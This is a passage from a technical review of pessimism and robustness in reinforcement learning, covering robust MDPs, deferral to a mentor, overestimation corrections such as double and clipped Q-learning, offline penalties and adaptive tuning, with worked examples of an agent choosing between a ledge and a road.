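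*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends the contamination model for systems that face random disturbances, attacks or outliers in their data. A common alternative is to allow every distribution that differs from p by at most R in the probability of any event. That set contains the contamination set, so the contamination model is less cautious. Wang and Zou state this inclusion correctly but draw the opposite conclusion.

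### Contamination on the ledge

Softened pessimism puts weight κ on the agent's own worst action. Contamination is similar but puts its weight on the worst state anywhere. Suppose the foot of the ledge is a state worth −100, the far end is worth 10 and the end of the road is worth 5. Reaching the far end takes four moves from the fork, and contamination can send the agent to the foot of the ledge on any of them. It can do the same on the road, where no action is bad.

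| Route from the fork | Softened pessimism, κ = 0.02 | Contamination, R = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Open ledge | 3.53 | 1.46 |
| Ledge with a railing that costs 2 | 8 | −0.38 |
| Road, one move | 5 | 2.90 |
| Road, ten moves | 5 | −14.21 |

With a one-move road, the agent switches from the ledge to the road at about 0.0154 under both methods. Contamination lowers the road's value, but the risk on the first move away from the fork is the same for both routes and doesn't affect the comparison. If the road takes ten moves, the two methods disagree, and contamination favours the open ledge at every R below 1 because the ledge takes fewer moves and so has fewer chances of a disturbance. Contamination also gives the agent no reason to build the railing, since railings don't affect the hypothetical disturbance. In ordinary cliff walking, it leaves the agent on the edge, which is the shortest route.

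*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) points out that, in a task that never ends, the penalty term from contamination is the same whatever the policy. Every action in every state loses the same amount, so the loss can't change which action is best. The agent therefore acts as it would in an ordinary decision problem with a discount factor of γ(1 − R) instead of γ. With γ = 0.95 and R = 0.1, the new factor is 0.855, and the weight on a reward ten steps away falls from 0.60 to 0.21. The agent becomes more short-sighted, and the size of the possible catastrophe has no effect on its choices. A natural baseline for these methods is therefore ordinary Q-learning with the lower discount factor. Without it, an experiment can't separate the benefit of robustness from the benefit of a shorter horizon.

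*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the standard sets don't reflect realistic differences between training and deployment, and proposes one in which disturbances lead only to neighbouring states. If "neighbouring" means one move away, a disturbance can still cause a fall from the ledge but not from the road. At R = 0.02, the road is then worth 4.97 and the ledge 3.53, almost the same as under softened pessimism. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses Wang and Zou's original set and update, and adds a transformer, a type of neural network, to speed up learning.

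### Choosing from a list of models

A designer often has a few specific models of the environment in mind, such as a normal market and a crash, or two simulators that give different results. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (Sester and Decker, 2024) develops a version of Q-learning for this case. Each state and action has N candidate models, and the agent can draw samples from all of them.

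At each step, the algorithm uses past samples to estimate which candidate model gives the lowest reward plus discounted next value. It then draws a new sample from every candidate, but updates the action value only with the sample from the candidate it already picked. If it instead drew the samples first and used the worst, the estimate would be too low, because a sample can be low by chance even when the model is no worse than the others. For example, with two identical models of a fair bet that pays 1 or −1, the average would be −0.5 instead of 0, because the worse of the two samples is −1 three times out of four.

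Sester and Decker proved that the values converge to the robust optimum if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They also gave an error bound that users can calculate during training, but it is very loose. In one of their tests, with values no larger than 20, the average error after a million updates was below 0.1. The part of the bound that covers errors in the estimated models would be about 19.5 at 95% confidence, even if the updates were spread evenly over the table.

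That test used a betting game in which the agent sees how many of ten coins came up heads and bets on whether the next throw will have more or fewer. It wins 1 if it is right, loses 1 if it is wrong or the throws tie, and gets 0 if it sits out. Sester and Decker compared policies for a fair coin alone, for two short lists of coins, and for two larger sets of distributions centred on a fair coin. Each larger set is the smallest of its kind that contains the biased coin from one of the lists.

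| Policy prepared for | Reward per throw if heads has probability 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin only | −0.010 | 0.354 | 0.231 | −0.185 |
| Fair coin or 0.6 | −0.043 | 0.304 | 0.298 | −0.103 |
| Fair coin or 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.227 | 0.119 | −0.191 |
| Smaller set around a fair coin | 0.112 | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.151 |
| Larger set around a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The policy that prepares for a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads earns 0.050 less per throw than the ordinary policy if the coin is fair, and 0.067 more if the chance is 0.6. But it does worse than the ordinary policy on a coin with a 0.3 chance, which wasn't in its set. A small set protects the agent against the dangers the designer thought of, but may leave it more exposed to others. The policy for the larger set never bets, because a set that covers more dangers can make every bet look bad.

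The method also needs a simulator for every candidate model, so experience in one real environment isn't enough. The guarantee holds only for the models on the list.

### Plausible worlds and a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, object that robust methods assume roughly correct probabilities for every state, which an agent could get only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid. Their agent starts with a broad class of possible worlds and learns which are plausible.

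The agent gives each world-model a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes the results of actions. Before acting, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected return across those models.

Suppose the agent has three models of the ledge.

| Model | Agent's belief | Expected return from crossing |
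|---|---|---|
| The ledge is sound | 90% | 10 |
| It collapses on 10% of crossings | 7% | −1 |
| It always collapses | 3% | −100 |

An agent that averages over its beliefs values the crossing at 5.93 and crosses. With β = 0.85, Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps only the first model, so it crosses too. With β = 0.95 it keeps the first two, rates the crossing at −1 and takes the road. With β = 0.98 it keeps all three.

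Each model covers the whole environment, so a model with an east wind has it throughout. The agent therefore avoids the exaggerated caution that rectangular sets cause, but it can't use a simple Bellman equation.

The agent also has a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds the worst-case value of its own best plan by more than a random margin. It also defers if its own best plan has a worst-case value of zero, the minimum, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of 0.4, the sampled mentor's value is 0.9, and the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with probability 0.25.

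Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads earns a reward of 1, tails earns 0.5 and the mentor flips a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause an event for the first time, even if the designers can't describe the event. The proof relies on a "doomsday" model for each event, which makes the same predictions as the true model of the world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations before the event can't distinguish the two models, so their relative probability stays the same until then. As long as the agent keeps the doomsday model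 in its set of models, any plan that causes the event at the next step has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either finds a better plan or defers.

The probability that the agent ever breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the doomsday model. If that prior is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be within one hundred-millionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could act alone at first, so that the true model starts with a higher probability. This would raise the doomsday model's probability in the same proportion.

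The theorem applies equally to harmful and beneficial new events, such as a first explosion or a first cure, so the agent will also tend to leave the beneficial ones to the mentor. The theorem also doesn't protect against disasters that the mentor causes.

The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are both among the agent's models, and that the rewards it receives stay above some positive minimum. The safety result also requires that a program can recognise the event within set limits on time and memory. The performance results hold only in the limit and don't bound how long the agent will need its mentor.

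Nobody could run this agent with a broad class of models. Suppose each model is a program and its prior probability halves with every extra bit of length. A 40-bit doomsday model would have a prior of about one in a trillion, and the agent might have to consider a trillion other programs before reaching it. For each program, it would have to predict the results of every possible plan over an unlimited future. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple, though they hope it will inspire practical approximations.

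*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues) considers a separate safety check that could block another system's actions. The check would estimate an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks a given safety rule, allowing for different plausible hypotheses about the world. Unlike the result about precedent, this check requires someone to write the rule down.

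### Caution in unfamiliar situations

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tested a practical method that also plans for the worst of several plausible models. Their agent is given the rules for how its environment moves from state to state, but the rewards are uncertain and no actions are labeled as safe or unsafe.

In the first task, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and earns 1 for choosing the matching label and 0 for a wrong one. It can also ask for help, which always earns 0.25. After training, the agent sees images of clothing or letters, for which it has never seen rewards. Asking for help is the sensible choice, but an agent that relied on a single network's predictions asked for help on fewer than 2% of clothing images.

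The researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards, starting each from a different random initialisation. In each of 100 rounds, the algorithm draws N of the networks, finds the k that predict the lowest rewards for the current policy, and shifts the policy towards actions for which those k predict higher rewards. With k = 1 and N = 20, this roughly maximises the average of the worst 5% of predictions. The networks all predict a reward of about 0.25 for asking for help, because that was always its reward, but their predictions differ on how to label a boot. If their predictions for "seven" range from 0 to 1, that label may have a good average, but asking for help has a better worst case.

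| Images | One policy for all images: share of requests for help | Separate policy for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | 6% | 68% |

These figures are for the most cautious setting, 1 of 20. Caution about strange images did little harm to performance on familiar digits, where every policy classified at least 96.9% correctly and the most cautious ones asked for help less than 2% of the time.

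The gap between the two columns has the same cause as the difference between a fixed wind and a rectangular set. With a separate policy for each image, the algorithm can pick the network that predicts the lowest return for that boot. With one policy for all images, it has to pick a network whose predictions are low on average, and a network that predicts a low return for one boot may predict a high return for the next. The same 2,000 networks can therefore produce more caution when the worst case is chosen for each image than when it is chosen once.

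In the second task, no action is safe for every image. Choosing label *a*, from 0 to 9, earns a reward of *a* + 1 if it is right and loses (*a* + 2)/9 if it is wrong. A random guess averages −0.1 whichever label is chosen, but the loss for a wrong answer rises from 0.22 for label 0 to 1.22 for label 9. On images of clothing, the more cautious agents chose lower labels. When the researchers added a help option that gave a reward of 0.05 if a signal was on and a loss of 1.22 if it was off, the cautious agents asked for help much more often than the others when the signal was on and never when it was off.

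The agents had to learn this caution. With 1% of the training images and some noise in the rewards, even the most pessimistic setting didn't increase requests for help, because the networks hadn't yet learned that help was reliable. With 10% of the images, pessimism increased requests for help more than it did with the full set.

In the last task, which involved several steps, a car on a small grid earned 1 for each space it moved forward and lost 2 for each space in the ditch and twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditch. When they appeared on the road, the ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed, while the cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and the pessimistic agent acted as if their predictions were correct.

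The method can fail when every network makes the same mistake, because the agent then has no reason for caution. When the most cautious agent didn't ask for help with a letter, it was usually a letter that resembles a digit, such as "o" or "s". The method also needs a table of states and an exact calculation of each policy's value, and it doesn't account for uncertainty about transitions, which robust Markov decision processes address.

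### Does pessimism stop exploration?

An agent that avoids actions that might be bad may never learn that some of them are good. At β = 0.95, the agent with three models of the ledge takes the road, where it learns nothing about the ledge. Its beliefs therefore stay the same, and it will still take the road after a thousand trips.

The objection doesn't apply to Wang and Zou's method or to Sester and Decker's. Both are off-policy, like Q-learning, so the agent can explore freely in a simulator and act cautiously only afterwards. Exploration and caution conflict when the agent has to learn in the real world, where each experiment can do harm.

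Cohen and Hutter let the mentor explore. Once the mentor has crossed the ledge safely, the agent can rule out the model in which it always collapses. Each further safe crossing makes the 10% model less plausible. The agent crosses by itself after seeing four safe crossings if β = 0.95, but needs to see 42 if β = 0.999. A more pessimistic agent therefore needs more demonstrations, and the mentor takes the risk during each of them. If the ledge did collapse 10% of the time, she would have about a 1% chance of surviving 42 crossings.

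The agent also depends on what the mentor is willing to try. If she always takes the road, the agent will do as well as she does, which is all that the theorem guarantees, but it may never learn that the ledge gives twice the reward. Someone still has to decide which risks are worth taking to gain information, and deferral gives that decision to the mentor.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can decline to act instead of asking for help. The setting is a bandit problem, in which choices don't affect later ones, but a single reward or loss can be arbitrarily large. The algorithm acts only within a trusted region where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. This test is weaker than Cohen and Hutter's, which stops the agent if even one plausible model predicts disaster, and it leaves more room to explore. If the situations are drawn independently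 from one distribution and certain other conditions hold, the average loss per round compared with the best policy shrinks to zero.

That guarantee is hard to extend to problems where one mistake can affect everything that follows. As Cohen and Hutter note, general environments can contain traps, from which no later action can recover. No agent can have a similar guarantee for all such environments, because an agent can't always tell which untried action leads to a trap.

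## Caution about errors in learned values

In most papers on deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to estimate values, "pessimism" refers more narrowly to lowering a learned value because it may be wrong, whatever the risk in the environment. Cohen and Hutter's agent also acts on its own uncertainty, but it considers whole models of the world, while the agents in these papers usually have no model and correct the values directly.

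### Why the maximum is too high

Suppose a state has two actions, both truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the higher estimate averages 0.5. With eight such actions, the highest averages 0.99. Each estimate is right on average, but taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high.

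Q-learning passes this error on to earlier states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a loop in which inflated targets lead to inflated updates, which raise the next targets further. If taking the maximum added 0.5 in every state and γ were 0.95, the values would end up 0.95 × 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 9.5 too high. When the values are stored in a table, the noise averages out as the agent gathers data, so Q-learning still converges. A neural network's errors may never average out, because the same parameters have to fit many states at once.

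Even when action values are stored in a table, the bias shrinks slowly. Döring, Wille and colleagues (*ADDQ*, 2025) proved a lower limit on the bias for a state with k equally good actions whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. After N tries of each action, the limit is about 0.68 σ√(log k)/√N, before discounting. With eight actions, σ = 10 and 100 tries of each, it is about 1 point, and halving it takes four times as many tries.

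Döring and colleagues stress that errors in action values do damage when they are uneven. Adding 5 to every action value leaves the best action the same. But if one route leads to a state with many noisy actions and another to a state with a few predictable ones, Q-learning overrates the noisy route more and may choose it even when it is worse.

### The lower of two estimates

In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed Double Q-learning, which learns two tables of action values from different samples. The algorithm uses one table to pick the best next action and takes that action's value from the other. An upward error in the first table can still affect the choice, but it does not inflate the value.

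This can make the result too low. Suppose the actions are truly worth 1 and 0, with the same errors of 1 up or down. The worse action has the higher estimate in the first table a quarter of the time, and its estimate in the second table averages 0. The next state's estimated value therefore averages 0.75 instead of 1.

Clipped double Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, goes further and uses the lower of the two values for the chosen action:

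target = r + γ min{ Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′) }

| How the next state gets its value | Average if both actions are worth 0 | Average if they are worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value in one table | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Action from one table, value from the other | 0 | 0.75 |
| Action from one table, lower of its two values | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Correct value | 0 | 1 |

This method takes the minimum over two estimates of the same action's value, whereas full pessimism takes it over different actions. In the ledge example, once both tables are accurate, they both give 10 for going forward from the third square, so the minimum is still 10 and the agent crosses.

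Clipping became standard for robots and other systems with continuous actions. In these systems, an agent usually has an "actor" network that chooses actions and a "critic" network that estimates their values. Training pushes the actor towards the actions with the highest estimated values, even when those estimates are too high, which has the same effect as taking a maximum.

Researchers later generalised the minimum to

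cautious value = mean of the estimates − β × their spread

where the spread is the standard deviation. Estimates of 12 and 8 have a mean of 10 and a spread of 2, so β = 1 gives 8, the lower of the two. Setting β to 0 gives the plain average, 0.5 gives 9, and a negative β makes the agent optimistic. For two estimates, β = 1 always equals the minimum. For 12, 10 and 8 the spread is 1.63, and reaching the minimum takes a β of about 1.22. Unlike κ, this β is not a probability, and its effect vanishes when the estimates agree.

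### One formula for two beliefs

*Balanced Q-learning* uses the same formula as softened pessimism to correct overestimation. In Gaskett's method, κ is the probability that the worst action will follow, while in *Balanced Q-learning* it only offsets an error in the estimates.

These two purposes require different values of κ. If two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates are off by 1 in either direction, the maximum averages 0.5 and the minimum −0.5, so κ = 0.5 removes the bias. On the third square of the ledge, the actions are worth 10 and −100, so errors of 1 can't change which one looks better. The maximum therefore has no bias, and the right correction is κ = 0, while κ = 0.5 would give the square a value of −45. But if an attacker could seize control 2% of the time, κ would have to be 0.02 on that square, no matter how accurate the estimates were.

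The Balanced Q-learning agent starts with κ = 0 and adjusts it after each update:

κ′ = κ − ηδ / (γ [maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − minₐ′ Q(s′,a′)])

Here δ is the prediction error, the target minus the old value, and η is a step size, which the experiments set to 0.2. The agent limits κ′ to between 0 and 1, uses it for the next target, and keeps a running average as the new κ. Suppose the old value was 22 above the target and there is no discounting. If the next state's actions are worth 10 and −100, κ rises by 0.2 × 22/110 = 0.04, which lowers the target by 4.4. The gap between the action values cancels out, so the target always changes by a fifth of the last error as long as κ′ stays within its limits.

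The paper describes Gaskett's rule as a similar formulation with fixed weights, and criticizes it for requiring those weights to be known in advance. Fixed weights make sense for Gaskett's purpose, because how often a motor fails is a fact about the equipment, and an agent can't learn it from prediction errors in a simulator where the motor never fails.

The first test was designed to expose overestimation. Going right ended the episode with a reward of 0, while going left led to eight actions whose rewards varied by up to 1 around a common average. When that average was −0.1, Q-learning went left too often and needed about 4,000 episodes to recover, while Balanced Q-learning did so within a few hundred. When the average was +0.1, overestimation helped, so Q-learning did well. Balanced Q-learning matched it, and Double Q-learning did relatively poorly.

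The researchers then trained neural networks on simplified Atari video games and several other tasks. They compared the method with DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and with four published corrections for overestimation.

| Task | DQN | Best of the four other corrections | Balanced Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 8.15 | 7.86 | 13.02 |
| Space Invaders | 37.46 | 44.35 | 84.95 |
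| Seaquest | 11.99 | 10.56 | 16.33 |
| Freeway | 45.00 | 45.01 | 45.21 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 84.94 | 111.02 | 106.48 |

Balanced Q-learning had the highest average on seven of eight tasks, although its lead on Freeway was smaller than the variation between runs. Some of the larger gains may have little to do with estimation errors. In the video games, the agents kept making 10% of their moves at random, and the scores include those moves. An agent that gives weight to bad actions avoids places where a random move is dangerous, which raises its score even if all its estimates are exact.

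The paper's cliff-walking test suggests that this happens. Only the agent's exploration is random in that grid, so no noisy rewards inflate the maximum, but the Balanced Q-learning agent still kept away from the edge. The paper acknowledges that the method converges to more risk-averse values than Q-learning, which may not maximise reward. If the method only corrected estimation error, its effect would fade as the estimates improved. None of the comparisons includes Expected SARSA, which accounts for exploration directly and would help to separate the two effects.

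### Actions missing from the data

An agent that learns by acting can correct an overestimated action value by taking the action, getting less reward than expected and lowering the estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or driving logs, and can't try actions before deployment.

Suppose a dataset contains a thousand crossings of the ledge by careful walkers, none of whom stepped off. A network trained on it still produces a value for stepping off, extrapolated from other states and actions, and another thousand careful crossings would not correct an error in that value. If the value is 30, taking the maximum over actions makes the third square worth 30, the error spreads back to the fork, and the trained agent steps off.

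Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe two earlier remedies. Policy constraints keep the agent close to the behaviour in the dataset, which limits the agent if that behaviour was poor. Conservative methods lower the values of actions outside the data. The best known, conservative Q-learning (CQL; Kumar and colleagues, 2020), does this by adding a penalty during training, which widens the gap between those values and the values of actions in the data. In the ledge example, CQL would push the value of stepping off below 10.

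Bai and colleagues object that CQL penalises all unfamiliar actions equally. If a dataset contains robots walking at 1 and 3 metres per second, walking at 2 is probably safe, but CQL tends to avoid it. Their method, pessimistic bootstrapping, trains several networks from different starting points, as Mohammedalamen and colleagues did, and uses the spread of their estimates to measure uncertainty. The spread is larger where data are scarce.

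The method subtracts a multiple of the spread from two kinds of target. For transitions in the dataset, each network's target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action, minus a multiple of that action's spread. The learner also samples actions from its current policy. Many of these are missing from the data and have no observed reward, so the target is the network's own current estimate minus a multiple of the spread. This second multiple starts large, because early uncertainty estimates are poor, and shrinks during training.

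Suppose half of the networks value stepping off at 30 and the other half at −10. The mean is 10 and the spread is 20, so subtracting the spread once gives a cautious value of −10. All of the networks value going forward at about 10, so its cautious value is also about 10. The cautious value of stepping off is still 90 points too high, but it is low enough that the agent goes forward.

Bai and colleagues relate their penalty to one from the theory of offline learning. For a table of values, that penalty is β/√(n + λ), where n is the number of times the action appears in the data and λ is a small constant. With β = 20 and λ = 1, the penalty lowers the value of an action that never appears by 20, one that appears 3 times by 10, and one that appears 99 times by 2.

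Pessimistic bootstrapping was tested on D4RL, a collection of offline datasets, using three simulated robots and five datasets for each, ranging from random movements to expert ones. Scores are normalised so that 100 is roughly expert performance. Averaged over the 15 tasks, pessimistic bootstrapping scored 74.37 and a variant with more diverse networks scored 76.66, compared with 67.35 for CQL and 67.55 for the best method with a policy constraint. The advantage was clearest on datasets of mixed or middling quality, where a good agent has to improve on the behaviour it learns from. These results are from 2022 and are mainly of historical interest, but they support the case for matching the penalty to the uncertainty.

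Bai and colleagues found that too much pessimism reduced performance. When they set the targets for unfamiliar actions to zero, the most pessimistic choice they considered, the values became too low. But when they penalised only the actions in the dataset, the values of unfamiliar actions remained unreliable.

How much pessimism an offline agent needs depends on the data. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, notes that when a dataset covers only some states and actions, pessimism is often needed to keep the agent within them. If the dataset included enough falls from every square of the ledge, ordinary Q-learning would learn the correct value of stepping off.

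### Pessimism compared with stabilising the network

Agents that can gather new data have less need for pessimism. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) tested 64 versions of a popular actor-critic algorithm on 14 simulated robot tasks, running each version ten times on each task. Each version combined up to three kinds of change to the algorithm.

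One kind of technique corrected overestimation, either by using the lower of two critics' estimates or with one of two methods that adjust β during training. Another kind constrained the critic network. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales the signals inside each layer, which limits how extreme the outputs can become. The third kind kept the network able to learn, for instance by periodically resetting its weights while keeping the collected data.

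General changes to the network usually helped more than corrections for overestimation. Layer normalisation and spectral normalisation even reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to do so. Adding pessimism often worsened the performance of agents that already had a stabilised network.

Using the lower of two critics' estimates helped in locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite benchmark but clearly hurt in manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as pushing an object or using a hammer. It also hurt in one locomotion task, a hopping robot, and neither resets nor layer normalisation fixed this. An experimenter who tested only walking robots could easily have concluded that taking the minimum is a safe default.

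Overestimation was still the measure most strongly associated with low returns, except on the hardest tasks, which involved a simulated dog. On those tasks, unstable training seemed to be the more basic problem, and layer normalisation led to good policies where earlier agents without a model of the environment had failed.

The recommended changes didn't always help either. Layer normalisation did poorly on MetaWorld. When the agents learned from camera images, it lowered the score on one task from 172.9 to 87.6, though this result comes from only three runs. Nauman and colleagues conclude that the results from robot sensors don't transfer directly to images.

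These experiments don't show that offline agents can do without pessimism. Bai and colleagues tried replacing their penalty on unfamiliar actions with spectral normalisation and other substitutes, and found that only the penalty worked reasonably well. A stabilised network may produce less extreme values for an untried action, but only data or an explicit penalty can train it to assign that action a lower value than familiar ones.

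### Tuning pessimism during training

Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, showed that cautious values learned with two critics are exactly right only if the critics come to agree or β, the weight on their disagreement, falls to zero. Otherwise the deductions for disagreement accumulate in the same way as overestimation. With γ = 0.95, β = 1 and a lasting spread of 2 in every state, otherwise accurate critics would end up 0.95 × 2/(1 − 0.95) = 38 points too low. In the paper's experiments, the disagreement never disappeared completely.

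Whether a deduction helps depends on the direction of the error. With the earlier estimates of 12 and 8, the minimum is closer than the mean if the true value is 7, but if the true value is 11, the minimum is off by 3 and the mean by only 1.

An underestimate can also last longer, because the agent avoids the action and never learns its real value. If the alternative is worth 9, an agent that uses the critics' mean estimate of 10 will try the action, while one that uses their minimum of 8 will not. Too much pessimism does the most harm when the agent still has useful things to discover and when the critics were not overestimating.

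No single β suits every task. The 2024 paper on validation buffers found that a pessimistic agent did best with a simulated humanoid and an optimistic one with a hopping robot. *Double Gumbel Q-Learning* (Hui, Courville and Bacon, 2023) reported a similar pattern across 33 tasks. Its method uses one critic, which also learns how far its targets scatter around its estimate. The method then adds a fixed multiple of that scatter to the target. With the default multiple of −0.1, it beat standard methods on the combined score. The score improved further when the best of five multiples, from −0.5 to 0.5, was chosen for each group of tasks.

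Other methods adjust β automatically. One chooses among a few levels of pessimism, favouring whichever has recently earned more reward. Others estimate the critics' error and adjust β to reduce it, but the estimate may be too low if it uses the same data that trained the critics.

Validation Pessimism Learning, which Nauman and colleagues proposed in the validation-buffer paper, keeps a small share of the agent's experience out of critic training and uses it to adjust the pessimism coefficient β. For each recorded action in this held-back data, the method compares the critics' average value with the cautious target, and it adjusts β to shrink the squared difference. β rises when the targets are usually too high and falls when they are usually too low.

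Over 20 tasks, the method outperformed its baseline by 48% with 2 training updates per step and by 27% with 16. The baseline was an actor-critic agent that used the lower of two critics' estimates. Holding back about 3% of the data for tuning gave most of the benefit, while holding back half hurt performance more than the tuning helped. The method assumes that the critics are accurate on average for recorded actions. Those actions are less likely to exploit the critics' errors than the ones the actor now prefers, but if the critics are wrong about them too, the method will adjust β in the wrong direction.

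### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Double DQN, the usual adaptation of Double Q-learning to neural networks, trains only one network and uses an older copy of it to value the chosen action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that Double DQN cut DQN's overestimation by a factor of 3 to 5 and raised median performance by 20% on 49 Atari games. But the older copy shares many of the current network's errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) returns to the original method of training two separate value functions, each of which supplies targets for the other. Across 57 Atari games, it performed better than Double DQN overall and overestimated less.

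*ADDQ* (adaptive distributional double Q-learning) varies the correction from action to action. It learns a distribution of returns for each action and compares its variance with the average variance across all actions in the state. If an action's variance is more than 25% above the average, the target gives ordinary Q-learning a weight of 0.25 and Double Q-learning a weight of 0.75. If the variance is more than 25% below the average, the weights are reversed. Otherwise, they are equal.

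An agent can estimate an action's average return accurately even when the returns vary widely. Döring and colleagues show that in a simple case the learned variance settles around the true variance of the rewards, however many samples the agent has. Their method can therefore keep correcting an action's value after the agent has estimated it accurately. This does no lasting harm in the tabular case, where the paper proves that any changing mixture of Q-learning and Double Q-learning converges to the same values as either method alone. Balanced Q-learning lacks this guarantee because its minimum over actions can lower the final values.

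On ten Atari games, the adaptive method scored higher than the Q-learning and Double Q-learning versions it combines, and it never failed completely, whereas each of them sometimes did. On simulated robots, it improved on both but fell far short of clipped double Q-learning. These results and those from MetaWorld suggest that the right amount of correction depends on the task and the learning algorithm, and that a method's success in one domain is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

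Two papers from the summer of 2026 propose further ways to reduce overestimation. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) addresses problems with very many discrete actions, where the maximum is taken over a larger number of noisy estimates. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that clipped double Q-learning still leaves some overestimation, and varies the degree of pessimism partly at random so that the agent keeps exploring.

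### Large risks with accurate estimates

An agent that is cautious about errors in its value estimates can still take serious risks. Suppose it has crossed the railed ledge 10,000 times, and 1% of the crossings failed. The average return is 8.9, and with that much data, separate estimates will typically differ by only about 0.1. A new footpath always yields 6, but the agent has hardly any data on it, and its two estimates of the footpath's return are 9 and 3.

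| Route | True average | Mean estimate minus spread (β = 1) | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railed ledge, 10,000 crossings | 8.9 | 8.8 | −12 |
| New footpath, hardly any data | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Road, well known | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent that is pessimistic about its value estimates crosses the ledge, and one crossing in a hundred ends in a fall. It rates the completely safe footpath below both other routes. An agent that used CVaR and knew the true probabilities would take the footpath.

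The formula for estimate pessimism can also express risk aversion if the designer subtracts the standard deviation of the returns instead of the disagreement between estimates. The railed ledge's returns have a standard deviation of 10.9, and subtracting it gives the ledge a value of −2, however much data the agent has. The footpath's returns never vary, so it keeps its mean estimate of 6, and the agent takes it. Hui and colleagues distinguish risk-aware methods, which subtract the variation in returns to find a steadier policy, from ensembles of networks, which are meant to capture uncertainty about the values. A paper that reports "subtracting the standard deviation" should therefore specify whether that is the standard deviation of the returns or of the estimates.

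Agreement between estimates is also weak evidence of safety when failures are rare. If the agent's data contain a hundred crossings and no falls, every network's estimate for the ledge will be about 10, so the deduction will be close to zero. More crossings would reveal the falls, but an agent that considers only the average would lower its estimate to 8.9 and keep crossing.
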